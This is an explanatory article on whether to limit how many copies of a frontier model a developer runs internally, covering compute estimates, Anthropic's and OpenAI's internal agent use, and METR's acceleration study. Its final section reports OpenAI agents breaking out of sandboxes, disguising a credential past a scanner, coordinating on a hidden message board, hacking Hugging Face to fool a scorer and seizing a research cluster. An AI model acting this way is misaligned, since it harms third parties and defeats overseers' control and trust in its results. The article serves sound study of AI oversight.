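# Limits on how many copies of a frontier model a developer runs internally

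## Copies, internal use and the ways to limit them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The company that trains one can use it internally before release, sometimes for months, running a very large number of copies to write software, conduct experiments, test products and help build the next model. Lawmakers wrote most AI rules with a model's release to customers in mind. Researchers, legislators and the companies themselves have since begun to ask whether use before release should be limited, and whether to limit the number of copies or something else.

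A copy, or instance, is one running session of a trained model, working separately from other sessions of the same model. An agent is a copy that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Internal use, which many authors call internal deployment, is a developer's own use of its model, whether for research, coding, operations or testing. An external cap is a limit on what customers or the public may do with a model, such as a maximum number of requests per hour or a condition of release. External caps don't limit the developer's own use, so a company can run many copies of a model internally while offering it to only a few chosen customers or to none.

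### From one trained model to many copies

Unlike training a person, which produces one worker, training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that any suitable set of chips can load. The company therefore pays for training once, however many copies it runs. According to *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes a few dozen. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run copies of the model.

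Even a few dozen chips per instance overstates the hardware needed for a copy in the sense used here, because one loaded set of weights serves many sessions at once. To produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the chips must read the weights from memory. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, this means moving about 500 gigabytes. A single reading can serve every session waiting for its next token. According to calculations in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the total output of a 72-chip rack keeps rising until roughly 870 sessions share it.

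Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls the number of copies this compute can support "a key parameter for AI governance", because it determines how large an effect a new model has on the world on the day it is ready. The essay also notes that if a model needs a hundred times more compute per task because it reasons at greater length, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

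### Counting the copies

A rough count needs three numbers:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

As an illustration, a company might have 100,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens per second across all its sessions. Together they would produce 100 million tokens per second, enough to run 2 million copies of a model at 50 tokens per second each. A fleet of 100,000 chips is no longer large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025.

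The company can change two of the three numbers without buying more chips. The table below keeps the number of chips at 100,000 and varies the other two. Its last two rows use per-chip figures calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI calibrated those estimates against real tests.

| Case | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Copies |
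|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,000 | 50 | 2 million |
| Software doubles each chip's output | 2,000 | 50 | 4 million |
| Agents run at a fifth of the speed | 1,000 | 10 | 10 million |
| Agents run ten times as fast | 1,000 | 500 | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI, short inputs | about 5,600 | 35 | about 16 million |
| Epoch AI, long inputs | about 150 | 35 | about 430,000 |

Software could quite realistically double a chip's total output. Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Running more sessions on a chip also raises its total output, up to a point, but slows each session. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of chips running coding agents, compares hardware on that trade-off.

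Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from the length of the input. An agent that has worked for an hour has accumulated a long history of instructions, files and results, which the chips have to read for every new token. Epoch AI's short requests have 8,000 tokens of input and its long ones 128,000. The median request had 88,000 in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on one large model, so the lower of the two rows' figures is closer to how agents work. That figure is probably still too low, because chips can keep most of an agent's history in memory between steps instead of reprocessing it each time.

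New hardware also increases the number of copies a developer can run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Much of this gain comes from Nvidia's newest chips. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch AI's modelled estimate that one GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, though in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half its modelled throughput.

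The most detailed published estimate to compare with the 2 million figure is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which concerns GPT-5 in about September 2025. It measures work, whereas the formula counts sessions. Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted tokens into workers in two ways. Human thought runs at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the output would match 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

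The wide interval reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Epoch AI also notes that an older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, would have given about 100,000. The 7 million figure estimates what the chips could do on tasks that AI can perform at all. It doesn't measure how many copies OpenAI ran for itself, because most of those chips were serving ChatGPT's users. Under the formula above, 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million per second, or 4.4 million copies at 50 tokens per second each, so the illustration is at least of the right order of magnitude.

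Earlier and later estimates suggest that the number of copies is growing. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 parallel copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words per second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 a company will be able to use the resources that trained a model to run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) highlighted the essay's description of the result as a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million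 frontier-model agents at once. All of these figures are forecasts or calculations from hardware, and nobody has published an actual count.

In any case, a census would have difficulty defining a single copy, because agents start other agents. Quartz (2026) describes agents running for hours and spawning sub-agents, and Quilici and colleagues list bursts of short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context, among the defining features of agent work. Suppose a law allowed 10,000 copies. An agent that starts twenty helpers for ninety seconds might count as one copy or as twenty-one, and the law would have to specify whether the ceiling applied to the peak or to the daily average. It would also have to specify whether a session counts while it sits idle waiting for a program to compile. Counting sets of loaded weights instead would be simpler but would miss nearly all of the sessions. At one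 set per 72-chip rack, 100,000 chips hold about 1,400 sets, which together can serve more than a million sessions. A company could also get more work done without exceeding the limit by running each permitted copy ten times faster.

### Inside and outside the company

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals study it. A model used only internally gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that outsiders cannot tell which models a company is running for itself, what those models can do or what work they perform, unless the company chooses to say. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI did so for six months with GPT-4, one of the few public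 cases that Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) were able to collect in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

Safeguards tend to be weaker on models used inside the company. Companies train released models to refuse harmful requests and add filters as well. For research, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper suggest they do this because the users are known employees and refusals get in the way of the work. Stix and colleagues add that a company has less commercial incentive to refine a model's safety when no customer will see the model. They acknowledge that much of their account is conjecture, because companies publish so little about internal practice. The use of helpful-only models in research is better established.

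Internal and external use differ most in what a model can reach. A customer's chatbot cannot alter the servers it runs on, but an internal agent may be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, with little human attention to any single step. Authority here means everything the company lets a copy do and reach, including data, code, training runs, money and the internet. Employees also have deeper access than customers, and some can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Stix and colleagues expect that AI systems will increasingly be users of internal models themselves, possibly the only users.

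### Why large numbers cause concern

If testing shows that one copy of a new model is about as capable and as dangerous as a competent engineer, that is reassuring about one copy but is little evidence of what two million could do. The frontier AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's estimate, and only some of them do research. A company that could put even a tenth of 7 million digital workers onto its own research would have 700,000 of them, far more than any laboratory has ever had. If they did capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable, better models would arrive sooner and could then take over the same work. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason many researchers care more about the number of internal copies than the number serving customers.

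Epoch AI's simple model of how copies add up treats output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is around 1, by Epoch's own uncertain estimate. A company that doubles both gets twice as many copies and better ones, and its output rises about fourfold. But this assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, which is open to doubt. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reviews experiments with agents working in parallel and concludes that extra agents mainly add speed, and that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell similarly suggests that millions of virtual researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results.

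The objection is strong against the idea that a million copies amount to one superhuman mind, but much weaker against the concern about total power, because much consequential work divides easily. A million copies can search a million files for security flaws or test a million small variations on a training method, and none of them needs to be brilliant. Naam also concedes that the experimental data are thinner than one would like. The introduction to Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion mentions a case that challenges the sceptical view, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. Observers widely credit the solution to a large swarm of agents.

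Copies also share their flaws, because they have the same weights and any weakness that training left in one is present in all of them. They receive different instructions and do not behave identically, but a situation that brings out a weakness in one copy will tend to bring it out in the others. People have different upbringings, and their mistakes and temptations vary more, so using one copy to check another's work gives less protection than a second human reader would. Running many copies also makes rare failures common. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in a million actions, and each of 2 million agents takes a hundred actions an hour, the company should expect 200 such failures every hour. The worst flaw to share would be scheming. Under the definition Stix and colleagues use, an AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did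 not intend.

A third worry is that the people in charge could misuse the copies. Large projects have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Copies do not provide that check unless someone builds it in. Stix and colleagues describe arrangements in which only a company's leadership, or the chief executive alone, has access to the newest model. They also report that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok 3 for a time included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users noticed because the product was public. Outsiders would have no way to notice a similar instruction in an internal model, where one edited sentence could redirect every copy at once.

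### What a rule can limit

As of December 2026, no known law or published company policy sets a maximum number of copies. Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws on frontier models, and one federal bill, as these stood in January 2026. The requirements they describe are risk assessments, reports and conditions on release. The difficulty of choosing a unit to count partly explains why there is no cap. A simple cap would also treat all work alike, although copies do safety research as well as capabilities research. Stix and colleagues report that Google DeepMind expects AI to eventually perform the vast majority of the intellectual work relevant to AI safety.

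Computing power is easier to measure. A rule could cap the inference compute that a company spends on an unreleased model, or it could limit the percentage of the company's computing power that may go to capabilities research (a compute share cap). In the formula's terms, such a rule fixes the total flow of tokens, and the company can still choose between many slow agents and a few fast ones. Kwon and Casper consider thresholds on cumulative inference compute harder to game than definitions based on what a system is for, but note that computing power may not track risk. A cap in fixed units would also loosen quickly unless someone kept revising it, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold annually since 2023, according to a measurement Epoch AI published in September 2026.

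Limits on authority restrict what each copy may do, without restricting how many copies run. A million copies that can read code and propose changes pose a different problem from a single copy that can start a training run unsupervised. The usual safeguard is human approval, which becomes harder to provide as the number of copies grows. If 2 million agents each proposed one change a day, and all of the roughly 10,000 employees of the frontier companies did nothing but review them, each person would have 200 to review a day. A rule requiring human approval would therefore cap the number of useful copies in practice, provided that reviewers read what they approve.

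A rule can also impose a set waiting period, or deployment lag, during which a company may not use a new model for capabilities research. People can use that time to test the model and study its behaviour while the company continues the research with older models. Afterwards the company may run as many copies of the new model as its chips can support.

Finally, a rule can require stronger protections or a safety case for internal use once a model passes a capability threshold in testing, for instance in hacking or in automating research. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular use is acceptably safe. This kind of rule targets the danger most directly, but it depends heavily on the tests. Kwon and Casper warn that several AI systems working together can behave in ways that none of them shows alone, so a company that tests only single copies could miss what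 a large group of them would do. Enforcing this or any of the other limits requires someone who can see the company's records. One proposal is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

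## How much Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published counts of their internal copies, but in 2026 both published figures on the work those copies do, measured in lines of code, running time and money. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how many agents its researchers keep running. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has tried to measure how much faster Anthropic now improves its models and how much of that speedup comes from AI.

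### Anthropic's code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The company thinks 80% is, if anything, too low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because automatic generators, not people, produced some of the rest.

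In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction instead uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, which is slightly different because output had already begun to rise in 2025.) Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

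It is difficult to estimate research output from the amount of code written. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried, in a post whose assumptions some colleagues dispute. The post starts from a limiting case, which one reader spelled out in a comment. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half on other work, such as planning and reading results, and every finished piece of work needs both in fixed proportion. If coding took no time, the engineer could finish twice as much work and would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Either AI has also sped up the other half of the job, or engineers now use code more freely than they did when it took longer to write.

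Some evidence points to freer use. Anthropic says employees use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup, work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were evidently useful, but nobody had thought them worth that much of an engineer's time.

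### OpenAI's agents

The largest reported figure on internal use comes from Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In July 2026 the news site reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Transformer attributes this to a disclosure by OpenAI but doesn't quote it, and OpenAI's longer account of its own research, published in September, does not contain the figure, so it should be treated as second-hand. The figure also doesn't establish how large the share became. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, internal coding must have started at 1% of the computing power or less, but a rise from 0.01% to 1% would fit the report as well as a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

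OpenAI's September account, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

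OpenAI also compared how long its agents ran with how long its staff worked. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than staff worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 agent-hours per researcher per working day, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. A research staff of 2,000, for example, would have kept about 2,000 agents running on average, with higher peaks in office hours. Epoch AI estimated that, a year earlier, OpenAI's chips could have supported millions of digital workers.

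This inferred count is probably low. OpenAI says its measurements cover most, but not all, use of coding agents. They cover only the research organisation, and presumably leave out the sessions in which a model practises tasks during its own training. Agents are also common elsewhere in the company. The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, its coding agent, up from about 40% in August 2025, but notes that every such statistic comes from the company that sells the product. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that AI writes 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* explains that this could mean AI produces 80% of the lines or plays some part in 80% of the coding work, and Brockman's wording fits the second, weaker claim better.

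People still direct most of this work. Between January and August, OpenAI's agents took on more of every kind of research activity the company tracks, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. One internal team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents now do the troubleshooting.

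It is unclear how much computing power the internal agents use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, but the research and development half includes training and experiments as well as agents. *When AI builds itself* gives no figure for Anthropic's agent-hours. Neither company has shown how its agents' time is split between capabilities and safety research. METR began checking how Anthropic split its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

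### METR's measurement of Anthropic

Counts of code and agent-hours don't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company, examines that question. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

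The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On that estimate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one. Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

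The estimate relies partly on models that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the internal models undermines that argument. An outsider relying on public releases would have noticed the acceleration late or not at all.

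METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

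Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it took out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the cuts covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers can therefore see the benchmark trend but not much of the case for attributing it to AI. METR's own team did not fully agree either, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development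 Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling to define a threshold, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public report that it already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

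### Why ten times the copies do not give ten times the progress

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over the same period, the company's progress doubled. Exaggeration surely explains some of the gap, since people estimate their own productivity badly, but a gap would remain even if every answer were accurate.

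One reason is that AI assistance speeds up only part of what produces a better model. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) divides the inputs into computing power, data and research work, of which AI directly increases only the last. Linch compares this to building the atomic bomb, which would not have taken half as long if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more effort.

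Experiments are another constraint, because a researcher, human or AI, has to test a new training method on a cluster of chips to see whether it works. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that agents cut the time needed to write an experiment's code from days to hours but don't shorten the time needed to run it, so the queue for chips grows. Some experiments also have to run in sequence. If the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of a three-week training run, a thousand copies have to wait as long as one. Agents also compete with the experiments for hardware, because a chip that is running a copy of the model can't test a new one at the same time.

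Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple equation for this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI. If research compute stays fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour, and twelve times the labour gives a little under four times the progress. Karthik Tadepalli uses the equation to dispute METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. He argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and that those chips caused part of the acceleration. He calculates that AI's own share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, because his argument is about the chips used for experiments.

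Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a smaller speedup. If a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster, and the rest goes n times as fast, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ n) times as fast. The table applies both formulas to a company that multiplies its copies while its supply of chips for experiments stays the same. For simplicity, it assumes that copies are the only labour and that the work that can speed up does so in proportion to their number.

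| Copies multiplied by | Progress, by the equation above | Progress if a tenth of the work cannot speed up | Progress if half of the work cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 12.6 times | 9.2 times | just under 2 times |
| 1,000 | 45 times | 9.9 times | 2 times |

The effect of a limit on copies depends on which column applies. Suppose a rule forced a company to cut its increase in copies from hundredfold (the second row) to tenfold (the first row). By the equation, its progress would drop by 72%. If half of the work cannot speed up, its progress would drop by only about 8%, because nearly all the copies removed would have been waiting for something else.

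Nobody knows which column describes a frontier company today. METR saw no significant bottleneck in ideas, data, training or chips for experiments that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it says it is not confident in its current view. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may matter more as other factors diminish. At Anthropic, the first constraint to appear was that engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but well short of what it would need to replace human reviewers.

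### Judgement, and tasks with a score

Agents working without human direction have done much worse than the productivity figures might suggest. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a method called shadow evaluation. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars in model use and computing power to answer them. Because the original papers were not online, the agents could not look up the answers or have learned them in training. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and unambiguously rejected both.

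The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

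These agents left part of their budget unspent when they could have bought more inference, so a larger budget would have made no difference. More copies of the same model, with the same habits, might well have abandoned the same good ideas.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of the team are known sceptics about runaway AI progress, and say they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. The software around the model may explain some of the poor performance, since a commenter on the essay notes that budgeting time and deciding when to change direction depend on that software as well as on the model. The result is still compatible with METR's finding that people worked much faster with AI, because the shadow evaluations tested AI working without people.

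Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgement. It chose 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong path, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but experienced researchers still usually choose better.

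Agents do far better on tasks that come with a score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, proposing their own hypotheses and sharing findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not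 transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Thirty-three agents work about 800 hours in a single day, so even a strict cap on copies would hardly have affected this project. The same is true of Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents completed in 11 days. That task suited a team of agents because mathematicians had known since the 1990s that a proof existed, a long proof divides into smaller statements that different agents can work on, and a computer can check each piece within the system the agents already use, without a training run. Some capabilities research tasks are of this kind, such as making existing code faster, while others look more like the shadow evaluations.

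A company-wide limit of 5,000 copies would leave room for a hundred teams of fifty copies each. It would also exceed the average number of agents that a research staff of 2,000 would keep running at OpenAI's August rate. But that rate had more than tripled since the end of May, and four more triplings would take the same staff past 160,000 agents. A limit in the thousands would do little to stop one decisive project by a small team. It would restrict a company that wanted to pursue thousands of projects at once, but only if the company had enough chips to run the experiments and enough people, or good enough models, to judge the results.

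## OpenAI's 2026 incidents with unreleased models

In the spring and summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models twice broke out of the isolated environments where the company ran them. A single agent caused the first incident, and about 700 took part in the second. Comparing the two gives some evidence on whether limiting the number of agents would have helped, or whether the problem was what the agents could access.

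### A result posted against instructions

In the first incident, a model that could work alone for very long periods disobeyed an instruction to keep its work inside the company. This happened before OpenAI announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which an unreleased model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significantly better training method. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, should have blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this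 obstacle, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the result.

The harm was small, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although staff soon closed the submission, other entrants had already copied the method, and several later records in the contest cite it. In a separate case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner and told its user why.

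OpenAI stopped staff from using the model. It concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was an unjustified attempt to get into other employees' computing environments.

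Limited internal use resumed several weeks before OpenAI disclosed any of this on July 20. According to Transformer, the GitHub post was at least ten weeks old by then, which dates it to early May or before.

### The Hugging Face incident

The second incident arose from the training of several research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company was training them in May and June with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It had given many of these agents no internet access and no means of contacting each other, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12 one agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file. By May 26 an agent had found a way to reach the internet through the same service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

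A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the service, and the company opened a security investigation. The leaders responsible for the investigation did not know that a message board existed. They closed the holes they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

One of the tests was ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability by having each agent break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that it applies to customers' use. On July 8, agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found login credentials exposed on the public internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 11, the agents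 broke into Hugging Face's servers and then obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16.

OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. Between July 13 and 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led staff to the activity, which they connected to the Hugging Face breach the next day. By then, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, a week had passed since the breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and later added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

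Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and wrote the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They estimate that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a single internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

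Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, whereas OpenAI had said in its first disclosure that they were after the answers.

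In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical". But METR found that of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated that message as permission.

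METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the details of what the agents intended.

### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the incident in his 2026 Hinton Lectures, speaking only for himself. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary, Christiano argues that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people unable to stop them. The main differences in July were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

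The record supports much of this comparison. The agents began with a narrow aim, worked together and ended up controlling machines that OpenAI used for its research. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. But METR found that when agents reasoned about altering their records, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. The incident is good evidence that current models can carry out many steps of a takeover, but weaker evidence that they would aim for one.

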